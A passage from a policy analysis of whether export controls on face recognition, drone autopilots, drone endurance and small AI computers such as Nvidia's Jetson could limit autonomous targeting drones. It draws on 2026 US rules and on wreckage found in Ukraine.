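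Under this draft, a police system that searches a crowd for wanted people would have needed a licence for many destinations, while a phone's face check or a program that counts pedestrians would have needed none. A product that combines functions is harder to classify. SAFR, a commercial package, detects faces and people, tracks objects and checks faces against a watchlist, so it is not "solely" for detection. A version without the matching function would probably fall outside the entry.

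BIS's own reasoning exposed a weakness in this distinction. In the preamble, BIS argued that there was no longer an effective difference between systems that need the subject's cooperation and systems that work secretly. If that is right, an exempt access-control product may contain much the same matching software as a listed surveillance product. Whether an exporter needed a licence would then depend on what the company had designed the product for, as it does for intrusion software.

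The proposal would also have required exporters to get a licence to send any item on the control list to police, security agencies or prisons in countries under an American arms embargo or the strictest American sanctions. Firefighters and rescue services would have been exempt. Without the new entry, this requirement would have covered face recognition only if BIS told the exporter so. BIS expected the whole rule to produce fewer than 200 licence applications.

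BIS presented the proposed entry as a response to technologies that "can enable mass surveillance". Its wording spared most civilian products, at least on paper. The proposal drew 17 comments, but SIPRI found no sign by November 2025 that the US government had adopted it, and it was still not on the Commerce Control List in December 2026. In the eCFR, the equipment entry that BIS wanted to extend requires licences for lie detectors and fingerprint analysers but does not mention faces.

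### Blacklisting the Chinese suppliers

BIS had already put several Chinese makers of cameras and face recognition on the Entity List in October 2019, including Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. By July 2024 it had listed 103 organisations on human rights grounds.

The 2019 listing limited the companies' purchases but not their sales. According to its accounts, Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 81 billion in 2021. SenseTime's rose from about 3 billion to 4.7 billion over the same period, then fell to about 3.4 billion in 2023. That fall is weak evidence that the listing worked, since it came years later, when Chinese cities were also cutting their spending on surveillance. NSO seems to have suffered badly from the same kind of listing. One difference is that the Chinese firms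 had an enormous customer at home that did not care about American disapproval.

The listing's effect on the firms' technology is harder to judge. They lost direct access to the American processors they used to train their models, but from 2022 broader American chip controls affected listed and unlisted Chinese companies alike. SenseTime's software remained among the most accurate in US government tests after the listing. Bromley and Maletta describe China as a leading supplier of face-recognition surveillance to police forces around the world, and cite press reports of Chinese-made surveillance systems in Serbia and Hikvision equipment in the West Bank. Without the listing, sales might have grown faster and the software might have improved more, but buyers could still get these products.

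### Open models and rented software

A buyer who avoids the Chinese firms can get face recognition elsewhere. Researchers publish their methods and often their code, including ArcFace, the method behind the general model in Tu and colleagues' tests. The public-domain exemption would have kept published software outside the 2024 entry, so the rule would have mainly affected companies that sell finished systems.

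A finished system still has advantages over a free model, which needs a collection of named faces to search and, for work at a distance, suitable training data. Pictures for detecting people from drones are plentiful. VisDrone, a public collection, contains more than 2.6 million marked objects in footage taken over 14 cities, and several others exist to help rescuers find missing people. Pictures of known individuals, filmed from hundreds of metres away and paired with good portraits, are scarcer and cost more to produce. BRIAR has released such data to researchers, but its sponsors can decide who gets it, whereas nobody can do that for photographs already on the open web.

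The difference between 8 and 75 per cent in the long-range tests suggests that controlling specialised data and models might have some effect. Such a control would resemble the controls on military training data that Khlaaf and colleagues support. It would have less effect if techniques like Tu and colleagues' frame selection brought ordinary models close to specialised ones. A large state could also make its own data by filming volunteers.

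Microsoft, Amazon and Clearview AI also offer face recognition over the internet, so the software never has to leave their servers. A provider can see who its customers are and close an account, which no one can do with a downloaded model. In June 2020, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM backed away from selling face recognition to police, though no export rule required them to. Adding face recognition to an export control list would not by itself settle whether these services need a licence, because governments disagree about how export controls apply to hosted software in general.

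### Face recognition on drones

Several military projects have tried to combine face recognition with drones. In 2021 AnyVision, an Israeli firm now called Oosto, planned drones with biometric functions through a joint venture. In 2023 the American company RealNetworks reportedly signed a contract with the US military to adapt its face recognition software, SAFR, for a small autonomous drone. Special operations forces would use the drone for intelligence, surveillance and "target acquisition". SAFR is advertised for military drones, drone swarms and ground robots, with the promise that "one look is enough" whatever the pose or lighting. The independent tests of other models give little reason to believe this claim at long range.

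These projects show that armies want the capability, but a contract to adapt software is not evidence of a working weapon. Bromley and Maletta say the military work is for reconnaissance and intelligence, and only "potentially" for targeting.

In the better-documented military uses, the recognition software does not run on the weapon itself. Israel's army has reportedly used technology from the Israeli company Corsight AI to identify people in Gaza from crowds and drone footage. SIPRI also reports allegations that the army used data gathered this way to train and run Lavender, a system that helps choose targets. Ukraine has used Clearview AI extensively to identify dead Russian soldiers, and Bromley and Maletta think the software has probably also supported military operations. With this setup, the drone only has to supply pictures. A larger computer elsewhere can search for the face, analysts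 can compare the result with other intelligence, and a different weapon can carry out the attack.

The attack drones that investigators have recovered in Ukraine, including those from Zaporizhzhia, recognise kinds of object rather than particular people. This is partly because a truck is large enough to recognise from a height at which a face is too blurred to identify, and distinctive enough from above for the software to identify. The drone doesn't need names, portraits or a connection to a database, and for most of a war its operators have no interest in who is driving the truck.

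A control on face recognition would not have kept the software out of these weapons. The 2024 draft expressly exempted the software, and without that exemption the draft would also have covered the civilian trade that the drafters had tried to exclude.

Export controls on face recognition could make it harder to hunt named people. A government that wants to find a dissident at a demonstration, or put a journalist on a target list, benefits from a finished identification system, a large collection of faces and a vendor who keeps both working. These are commercial products with identifiable sellers, so a licensing officer could reasonably ask which police force or army wants them. The officer could also require evidence that the system is accurate at the intended distance, since a false match can lead to the arrest or death of the wrong person. Critics cited by Bromley and Maletta warn that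 dust, poor light and the presence of civilians make such errors more likely in war.

Even then, a refusal would stop only buyers who could not get the system from China or build their own from open models. It would not protect people from a weapon that attacks anyone it detects in an area. Such a weapon needs a person detector, which is free and works on a few pixels. The most detailed control on face recognition that any government has published would have exempted these detectors.

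## Would controlling autopilots and small drones help?

A person detector only marks where someone is in a picture, so a drone also needs an autopilot to reach that person. Autopilots cost less than the computers that run recognition software, and hobbyists had working versions years earlier. Export rules control autopilots mostly indirectly, by limiting the aircraft that carry them and the most precise sensors.

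### What an autopilot does

Without an autopilot, a quadcopter would tip over almost at once. The autopilot takes readings hundreds of times a second from gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers, which measure changes in speed and the pull of gravity. It compares the drone's tilt with the tilt needed to follow the pilot's commands or the planned route, then speeds up or slows down each motor to correct the difference. A slower cycle uses satellite navigation to correct the drone's position, so that it can hover in one place or fly between points on a map.

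Most hobby autopilots use a version of a method that the engineer Nicolas Minorsky described in 1922 for steering ships automatically. The method corrects for the size of an error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. This takes so little arithmetic that it runs on a microcontroller, a chip that costs a few dollars and also runs household appliances and factory machines. No threshold on computing power could cover that chip without covering much of the electronics industry.

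### ArduPilot and PX4

ArduPilot grew out of a hobbyists' website that Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, started in 2007. Lorenz Meier, a student at ETH Zurich, started PX4 a few years later. Volunteers and companies in many countries now maintain both. The software flies survey planes and crop sprayers, and ArduPilot also steers boats and small submarines.

Both projects publish their source code online under licences that let anyone copy and share it. Under the American rule on published software, that puts the code outside the export regulations, even if it works well in a weapon. The licences permit any use, so the maintainers can't forbid use in weapons.

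In June 2025 Ukraine's security service used ArduPilot in an attack on Russian bombers at several airbases, launching more than 100 small drones from trucks it had smuggled into Russia. Anderson recognised the software in footage of the attack and wrote on LinkedIn that he had launched ArduPilot from his basement 18 years earlier. Jason Short, another early developer, wrote that he would never have predicted this and had just wanted to make flying robots. ArduPilot's developers have a code of conduct that commits them not to knowingly help anyone weaponise systems that use the software, but it doesn't bind people who download it.

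Meier founded Auterion, which builds on PX4 and sells to armed forces. In 2025 it announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. A government can license exports of these kits because they are commercial products with a seller and a buyer, but it has no comparable way to license the free software they are built on.

Until August 2026, the United States controlled software "specially designed" to operate a listed drone, and the listing depended partly on how long the drone could fly. A company with its own closed flight software could need a licence to send a customer an update, while the exemption let volunteers publish equivalent code worldwide. The Commercial Drone Alliance and Consumer Technology Association (2026), two American industry groups, told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the operating code is generally identical whatever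 the flight time, because flight time depends on the battery. The groups had an interest in looser rules, but the design of ArduPilot and PX4 supports their claim, since each project uses the same code base for aircraft of very different sizes.

### Limits on endurance, range and sensors

Wassenaar's entry for drones covers aircraft designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's unaided sight. It applies if they can stay up for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they are also designed to take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots) or more. Exporters calculate endurance for still air at sea level. The entry lists few parts, mainly equipment for converting crewed aircraft into drones and engines for flight above 15,240 metres, and doesn't include ordinary autopilots.

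The Missile Technology Control Regime sets limits by range and payload. The G7 countries created it in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and set the payload threshold at 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Members agreed on a strong presumption of refusing to export any missile or drone that can carry that much for 300 kilometres. Drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a lighter load, or spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, fall in a weaker category, where each government decides case by case. The regime's list covers autopilots only in flight systems designed or modified for aircraft or missiles with a range of roughly 300 kilometres, so it does not cover hobby autopilots.

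Separate entries cover precise navigation sensors. One threshold for gyroscopes is a drift of less than half a degree an hour, measured over a month. Drift matters when a drone has to navigate without satellite signals. If its heading estimate drifts at a steady rate *r*, in radians an hour, then after *T* hours at speed *v* it will be about ½*vrT*² off course. After an hour at 100 km/h, a drift of half a degree an hour puts it about 440 metres off. A drift of ten degrees an hour, more typical of cheap sensors, puts it almost nine kilometres off. Because the error grows with the square of the time, a drone with the same cheap sensor would be only about 240 metres off after ten minutes. The threshold therefore covers sensors for long flights without outside navigation aids, but not those adequate for nearly everything else.

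Thermal cameras, which form images from heat and so work at night, have their own entries on export control lists, which distinguish them partly by frame rate. American rules are more lenient toward many cameras that deliver nine or fewer frames a second, because that is fast enough to find a roof leak but makes moving objects harder to follow.

### The American rules of 2026

Before 2026 American companies needed a licence to export a drone to any country except Australia, Canada and Britain if it met either endurance test. Under the interim rule of 20 January, drones that fly for between 30 minutes and an hour no longer needed a licence for export to Wassenaar's members, except Malta, Russia and Ukraine, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Drone Export Controls to Bolster Defense Industrial Base*. BIS also let companies export some long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers to close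 allies under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which replaces the licence with notices and reports. Drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres remained ineligible for the exception.

The industry groups thought this far too modest, citing BIS's own estimate that it would save only 30 applications a year. They asked for a three-hour threshold because, they said, foreign drones could already fly for nearly that long and inspecting pipelines, railways and power lines takes long flights. They also wanted BIS to drop the gust test, which they said discouraged American engineers from building sturdy aircraft for bridge inspections and rescues in bad weather. They said wind tolerance comes from ordinary motors and commercial flight software.

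BIS accepted both requests in the final rule, which took effect on 13 August. A drone that flies for less than three hours, and has no sensitive equipment or long range, is now subject only to anti-terrorism controls. Exporters can send it without a licence to any country except Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria, and the sanctioned regions of Ukraine, according to the law firm WSGR. BIS also removed the matching national-security controls on software and know-how, and companies can now send operating updates to most destinations without a licence (Lester, 2026, *BIS eases US export controls on drones*).

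BIS's reasons went beyond the foreign availability it had cited in January. According to DLA Piper, BIS also found that universities openly teach the knowledge behind drones that fly for more than an hour, and that open-source communities share it. BIS believed this made the old controls ineffective, while American companies bore a disproportionate burden.

The August rule also tightened some controls. Any drone designed to fly beyond the operator's sight is now on the control list, however short its flight. The listing brings such drones under the rules on military buyers and uses in a few countries. WSGR names Burma, Cambodia, China, Iraq, Nicaragua and Venezuela as countries where exporters must now check more carefully that a drone is not going to the armed forces. These rules don't apply to most of the world's armies, so a Texas company needs a licence to sell a 45-minute quadcopter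 to the Chinese army but generally not to the army of a country on none of the lists.

BIS kept the strict national-security control on drones of any endurance that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers, radars, gyroscopes or accelerometers. The law firm Steptoe quotes BIS's concern that adversaries would buy "inexpensive, low-endurance drones" for their "easily-removable payloads". Without that control, a buyer could use a drone to get a camera that would need a licence if sold separately.

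The industry groups asked BIS for a note to keep minor changes, such as a new user interface, from turning a civilian drone into a military item. BIS declined, and instead advised exporters to review any drone to which they add even one feature for a military customer, however insignificant, that civilian versions would not also include. A drone specially designed for military use falls under a stricter entry. BIS relaxed the rules on minor parts for these military drones, such as brackets, chargers, carrying cases and propellers. It also allowed the drones themselves to be sold to close allies under the Strategic Trade Authorization, provided that BIS has approved the model beforehand and the model cannot carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

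### Three drones under the old and new rules

Suppose an American company sells three drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight. The first is a quadcopter that has an ordinary camera, flies for 45 minutes and copes with 25-knot gusts. The second is the same quadcopter with a thermal camera good enough to be on the control list. The third is a small fixed-wing aircraft that flies for four hours. The company has a civilian customer in France, which belongs to Wassenaar, and another in Kenya, which doesn't.

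| Drone | Customer | Before 20 January 2026 | From 20 January | From 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45-minute quadcopter | France | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| 45-minute quadcopter | Kenya | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Quadcopter with listed thermal camera | France | Licence | No licence for the aircraft; camera needs its own check | Licence |
| Quadcopter with listed thermal camera | Kenya | Licence | Licence | Licence |
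| Four-hour fixed-wing drone | France | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Four-hour fixed-wing drone | Kenya | Licence | Licence | Licence |

For sales to France, the company may be able to use the Strategic Trade Authorization wherever the table shows "Licence". The January rule helped the company sell the quadcopter with an ordinary camera only to the French customer, while the August rule helped with both customers.

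The January rule did not mention cameras, so it moved the thermal quadcopter to the lighter control along with the ordinary one. The August rule moved the thermal model back. The company can still sell the Kenyan customer the aircraft without the thermal camera, but it has to apply for a license to include the camera.

The fixed-wing drone may also come under the missile rules, depending on its speed. At 70 km/h it covers 280 kilometres in four hours and stays below the rules' 300-kilometre limit. At 80 km/h it covers 320 kilometres, and the missile controls apply as well as the endurance control, even if it carries only a camera. A drone with three hours' endurance would have to average 100 km/h to reach the limit. Endurance is a crude measure of range, as the industry groups complained, because a hovering quadcopter and a fast aircraft can cover very different distances in the same flight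 time.

### Objections to the loosening

DLA Piper describes the comments on the January rule as broadly supportive. Arms-control advocates have objected more to the treatment of large drones. In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 km/h under the missile regime's less strict category, which ended the presumption that their export would be refused. Robert Menendez, then the senior Democrat on the Senate's foreign relations committee, said this made the United States more likely to export deadly weapons to human rights abusers. His objection applies only in part to the 2026 rules, because they did not open the 500-kilogram class to licence-free sale.

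A stronger objection is that officials learn from a licence application who is buying, how many and for what. Without one, the company has to screen the customer itself, and BIS may learn of a suspicious order only if somebody reports it. Foreign availability doesn't answer this objection, since American drones and parts may still be worth tracing even when a Chinese equivalent is on sale. Some foreign supply is also controlled. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that, under a rule announced in October 2026, Chinese exporters must file details of each shipment of gust-resistant drones that fly for between 30 minutes and three hours, and need permission to export specially designed autopilots.

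But the old American controls let officials see only American sales, and American firms make a small share of the world's small drones. BIS also has a limited number of licensing officers, and reviewing a bridge inspector's quadcopter takes time they could spend on thermal cameras. The objection would be stronger if anyone had shown that applications for short-endurance drones used to expose diversion. BIS's low estimate for the January change suggests that the part of the trade freed by the change gave officials very little to look at.

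The three-hour endurance threshold may not last either. The industry groups argued that endurance increases with battery capacity, which improves every few years, and they supported their figure by citing what foreign products could already do. The same argument will apply when those products reach four hours.

### The tariffs of the same day

On 13 August President Trump also raised tariffs on imported drones and parts, after a Commerce Department investigation into their effect on national security. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026) bases the tariffs on section 232 of a 1962 trade law. Since 3 September, importers have paid 100 per cent on drones over 25 kilograms, drones with thermal imagers, docking stations and certain critical components, and 25 per cent on smaller drones, according to Arnold & Porter's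 *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026). A 25 per cent tariff on further components begins on 9 February 2027. Total duties on drones and parts from the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and Liechtenstein are capped at 15 per cent, and on those from Britain at 10 per cent, if importers certify that nearly all the critical components come from those countries or the United States.

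The tariffs don't keep parts from foreign weapon makers, but the investigation behind them is relevant to whether export controls could. It found that American drone makers depend heavily on foreign motors, batteries and electronic speed controllers, the boards that drive the motors. The United States can't withhold parts that its own industry has to import. Over time, a larger American parts industry might give it more to withhold, and companies that build factories in the United States can get relief from the tariffs. Until those factories open, the tariffs raise component costs for the exporters that the other rule was meant to help.

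Lower paperwork costs may not bring those exporters many sales in Europe. CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026), a German trade-press article on the American rules, reports that European buyers worry that data could be intercepted or manipulated in American drones as well as Chinese ones.

### Where a threshold still works

Few of the small attack quadcopters used near the front in Ukraine would have met the old endurance test. They usually fly for well under half an hour because they don't need to return. The 2026 loosening therefore changed little for this kind of weapon, which Wassenaar's entry had never covered. Lowering the threshold to ten minutes would cover these drones along with nearly every camera drone on sale, and a weapon maker could still buy the parts separately.

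Russia's Shahed drones can fly well over 1,000 kilometres with a warhead of roughly 50 kilograms. Their range far exceeds the missile regime's limit, but their payload is far below 500 kilograms, so they fall in its weaker category. Their range distinguishes them from civilian drones, since hardly any farmer or film crew needs a small drone that flies 1,000 kilometres. But Russia now builds them itself, and export limits on finished drones don't stop its factories from importing ordinary electronics.

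Controls that cover only sensors past a performance threshold are easier to justify. A gyroscope that drifts by less than half a degree an hour costs far more than a hobbyist would pay, and most civilian drones don't need one because they have satellite navigation. The case for controlling thermal cameras is less clear. Firefighters, rescue teams and building inspectors use them on drones every day, so controlling the better models affects civilian work, though applicants such as fire brigades are easy to check. China is also a large producer of thermal cameras, so controls on the best Western models can more easily limit the quality of a buyer's night vision than deny it altogether.

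Export controls cannot usefully separate civilian from military flight control by hardware or software. Steadiness in wind, holding a position and following a route make a drone safe for civilians, and a weapon needs the same abilities from its autopilot. A government could still list autopilots "specially designed" for military drones, which would cover a jam-resistant model a company makes for an army but not a $100 hobbyist board running ArduPilot.

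## Would controlling small AI computers help?

The small AI computer looks like the best candidate for a control list among the five parts in a targeting drone. Its data sheet lists its speed, its chip comes from a fairly advanced factory, and the boards that matter most in the Ukrainian cases come from one American company, Nvidia. Wreckage from Ukraine is the main public evidence of what these boards do in weapons.

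### The drones at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on 24 August that software on board had made the final choice of target. According to *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), an account of the Times report by the independent Russian outlet Meduza, the drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft. Ukraine says Russia has tested AI versions of the aircraft over the city since May.

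Investigators inferred that the drones were autonomous. The wrecks had cameras but no antennas, and none of the six or so drones in the group was transmitting, so nobody could have been steering them. This evidence would also fit drones flying blindly to fixed coordinates, but these drones carried Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small AI computer. On the unencrypted computer from the fatal drone, Ukrainian experts found terrain images that helped the drone keep to its course, and code that they said showed which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

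People still made much of the decision, including the choice of a civilian site. The Insider reports that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was apparently looking for propane tanks. The victims died after the drone failed to get around a nearby building, which kept it from reaching a tank. No person confirmed the final target, however, so this was still autonomous targeting. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

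All the technical findings come from one side in the war. The Times's reporters photographed Jetson modules in two other wrecks, but their article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. According to *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, a commentary by an American lawyer (Jackson, 2026), Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. Jackson adds that in November the fact-checking site Snopes found no credible evidence against the story, but withheld a rating because Russian forces had not confirmed it. The evidence that nobody was steering the drone is strong, but the evidence that its software chose among targets depends on the experts' reading of code that outsiders have not examined.

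### The V2U drone and the S-71M missile

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), covers another Russian drone, the V2U, which carries a Jetson Orin on a Chinese carrier board. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. Its best evidence is that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have reached them, while those it intercepted in October and November had no outside link.

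CSIS also cites an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly detected vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, circled and then attacked. But V2Us still had modems a month or two later, so an operator may have intervened. CSIS says it cannot confirm its inference that the drones coordinate by sight instead of by radio.

Such weapons seem to be uncommon so far. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), another Washington research group, found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. Meduza reported that, as of August 2026, machine vision was still used at scale only to guide drones on the last stretch to their targets. Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea, so its Western suppliers would presumably want any control on these boards to restrict Russia but not Ukraine.

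The evidence is much weaker for the S-71M Monochrome, a new Russian cruise missile. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) announced on 12 August that the agency's specialists had found a Jetson Orin inside, which "may indicate" the use of AI. Such a computer could choose a target, but it could equally steer the missile towards one that a planner had chosen before launch. Determining which it did would require examining the software, which the agency has not published.

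### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia stopped direct sales to Russia in 2022, and the type of module in the missile came out a year later. The company told reporters that many resellers sell used Jetsons and that "we cannot track products after they are sold", according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. It promised to act against any customer it found violating American export controls. In 2025 it had told Tom's Hardware that the modules were consumer-grade products for students, developers and startups, and that it would cut off any distributor that broke the rules, according to *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*.

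Nvidia is probably right that it cannot follow a $249 board through several owners, but not all the trade is in second-hand boards. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) reports that the Finnish broadcaster Yle examined customs records and found that more than 300 companies had sold Nvidia products worth at least $108 million to Russian buyers since February 2022. The total covers all Nvidia hardware, including equipment far more expensive than a Jetson. Most of the hardware was already under American or EU sanctions when it shipped. Nvidia did not answer when Yle asked how it keeps its products out of Russia.

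In an older allegation, InformNapalm, a volunteer investigative group, said leaked emails showed that Nvidia had been in touch with the Russian drone maker Albatros since at least 2016 (reported in UAS Vision's *NVIDIA Technology Found in Russian Military Drones*). The group said the emails also showed Nvidia inviting Albatros to a conference in February 2024, after the United States had sanctioned the company. The invitation doesn't show that Nvidia sold Albatros anything, and it could have come from a mailing list. If the emails are genuine, though, nobody had checked the list against the sanctions.

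### How the law classifies a Jetson

Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, writes that AI accelerators are under export control but hardware that can run AI models locally is not. That is right for most destinations, but sanctions on Russia cover both.

A reply to christopher.wallwork's question *Jetson ECCN codes* on Nvidia's developer forum puts one industrial Jetson model in class 5A992.c of the American export control list. A reply to another customer, Lourens, puts the cheaper Jetson Nano kit in the same class, which covers mass-market products that use encryption. The boards are therefore listed because they can encrypt data, not because they can recognise a truck. Products in this class need an export licence for only a handful of destinations.

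Both of those models are older than the Orin. Nvidia's car-computer kits built around the Orin chip are EAR99, the label for goods not on the list, according to a forum reply to hfkou's *ECCN for Drive AGX*. That reply is not an official ruling, and Nvidia's *Export Regulations* page gives the company's own classifications for information only. Under either class, a shop could send a board to most countries without a license.

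The controls on Nvidia's data-centre chips use a different measure, total processing performance. This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits the chip handles at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, set the main threshold at 4,800. Lower tiers start at 1,600 and also take account of the chip's area, but they exclude chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

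TechSpot gives the speed of the $249 Jetson Orin board as 67 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance on that figure is

67 × 8 = 536,

or about a ninth of the threshold. Even this is generous. Nvidia's figure assumes that software can skip multiplications by zero, while the rule counts speed without that shortcut. On the legal method the board does about 33 trillion operations a second and scores about 270, an eighteenth of the threshold. An H100, the data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800.

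The American list also has an entry for chips that perform as few as eight trillion operations a second, but it mostly requires licences for exports to sanctioned countries and certain military buyers. So a low threshold is legally possible, but it is difficult to attach a demanding licence requirement to it.

### Chips and models with few sellers

The rules on data-centre chips work through a small number of companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre product unless they can show otherwise. One way to do this is to have an approved company confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The Orin chip has about 17 billion, by Nvidia's count.

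The Bureau of Industry and Security went further with its November 2026 rule on rented computing power. An overseas data centre that already sells a significant amount of it to companies based in countries of concern has 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Online shops' recommendation systems are exempt. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials see a high risk of diversion there. American-owned companies can file reports instead. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

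The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, shows how much officials can demand of such sellers. Under its conditions, total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

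Hosted AI models are even easier to control. After the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos and Fable models until 1 July. One order was enough because the models ran under Anthropic's control. A similar order could not recall the Jetsons already in workshops and universities.

Restricted products can get past export controls even when few companies sell them. Fortune (2026) described a growing list of American prosecutions and investigations over smuggled chips. According to TechSpot, an Indian pharmaceutical company sent Russia 1,111 servers over five months in 2024, 998 of them with H100 chips, and India's trade rules allowed it.

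But leaks matter less for data-centre chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of them working together, which is why the November rule focuses on a "significant volume" of computing. A few hundred smuggled chips are far too few. Each smuggled Jetson, by contrast, equips a drone, so a control that stopped nine boards in ten would still allow one working weapon for every ten boards ordered.

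### Lower thresholds

A government could lower the threshold until it covered the Jetson. The scores below use makers' advertised speeds, adjusted where necessary to exclude gains from skipping zeros. They are approximate because makers do not all measure speed the same way.

| Product | Approximate total processing performance |
|---|---|
| Add-on AI chip for a Raspberry Pi hobby computer | 210 |
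| $249 Jetson Orin board | 270 |
| AI processor in an iPhone 15 Pro (2023) | 280 |
| Minimum for the AI processor in Microsoft's "Copilot+" laptops | 320 |
| Nvidia RTX 4060, a gaming graphics card sold for about $300 | 970 |
| Main American threshold | 4,800 |
| Nvidia H100 data-centre chip | 15,800 |

A threshold of 250 would cover the Jetson along with recent expensive phones, many new laptops and nearly every gaming computer. Governments could exempt finished consumer goods and control only bare modules meant to be built into other machines. This would spare phone buyers but put most of the burden on robotics firms, farm-equipment makers and universities, the customers Nvidia makes the boards for.

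A computing threshold would also fail to separate last-stretch guidance from autonomous targeting. CSIS reports that mass-produced Molniyas have simple last-stretch guidance, which follows a moving, high-contrast object without identifying it. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 for the whole aircraft. This guidance needs less computing than recognising a vehicle, so a threshold could in principle fall between the two, but Russia has used the same computer for both. According to a Ukrainian analysis quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone*, the Jetson Orin in a downed Shahed steered it onto its target in the last stretch. The same module apparently selects targets in the V2U.

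### Substitutes

Russia's choice of parts suggests that Nvidia's boards have some advantage. In a sample of 705 AI-related components from Russian drones, CSIS traced 57 per cent of the processors to American companies. China supplied less than 9 per cent of all the components and was not among the leading sources of onboard computers. If Chinese boards were as good and as easy to program, they would probably appear more often. Nvidia's main advantage is probably its software, which engineers already know and which has a great deal of free code written for it.

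These figures cover what Russia buys while it can still get American boards, so they don't measure how quickly it could switch to others. Rockchip and other Chinese companies sell inexpensive single-board computers with AI processors, and phone chips now do similar work at similar speeds. Controls on chip factories would not cut off these alternatives either. Samsung makes the Orin on a process it calls 8-nanometre, and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has produced 7-nanometre chips since about 2022. The factory bottleneck that might have made small AI computers easier to control than radios or cameras is already weak.

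Russian engineers would still need time to adapt and test their software if they switched to a different chip. That might delay a new weapon by months, but the delay would come only once, because the next design can start from the new board.

### Location checks on the chip

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed location checks for advanced chips already under export controls. In one version of such a check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have signed. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose answer arrives *t* seconds after the message was sent is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A delay of ten milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

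Checking chips over the internet suits a data centre, which is always online and stays in one place. A farm robot or survey drone may work for weeks without a connection, and the later V2Us had no link through which a server could have checked them. Nvidia could make a board stop working unless it had recently passed a check, but then boards on research ships or in remote forests would fail too. The checks would also require secure hardware and permanent servers, a serious expense for a product that sells for $249.

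### Seller checks and serial numbers

Checks on buyers are cheaper, but they raise the price of a small sale by a much larger percentage than a large one. The servers that went from India to Russia cost about $270,000 each. If vetting a customer costs the seller $500, that adds about 0.2 per cent to the price of one server but triples the price of a single Jetson board. A sensible rule would therefore exempt small orders and apply to distributors and bulk purchases. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, according to CSIS. Equipping that many every month with a small AI computer would take more than 26,000 boards a year, which is far more than a school or hobbyist would buy but might not stand out among a large distributor's sales.

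Most of the 300 or more companies that sold Nvidia products to Russia appear only once in Yle's records. Nearly 80 have been on American or EU sanctions lists, so officials were evidently identifying some sellers. But controls that depend on such lists may come too late to stop a company that makes only one shipment.

Serial numbers and other markings can help investigators trace a sale and date a part, though reports on the S-71M differ. TechSpot dates its Nvidia module to March 2025, while HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* reports that the maker packaged the processor as recently as October 2025. On either date, the part went from an Nvidia supplier to a Russian missile in less than a year and a half, which is evidence against the idea that controls leave Russia with old stock.

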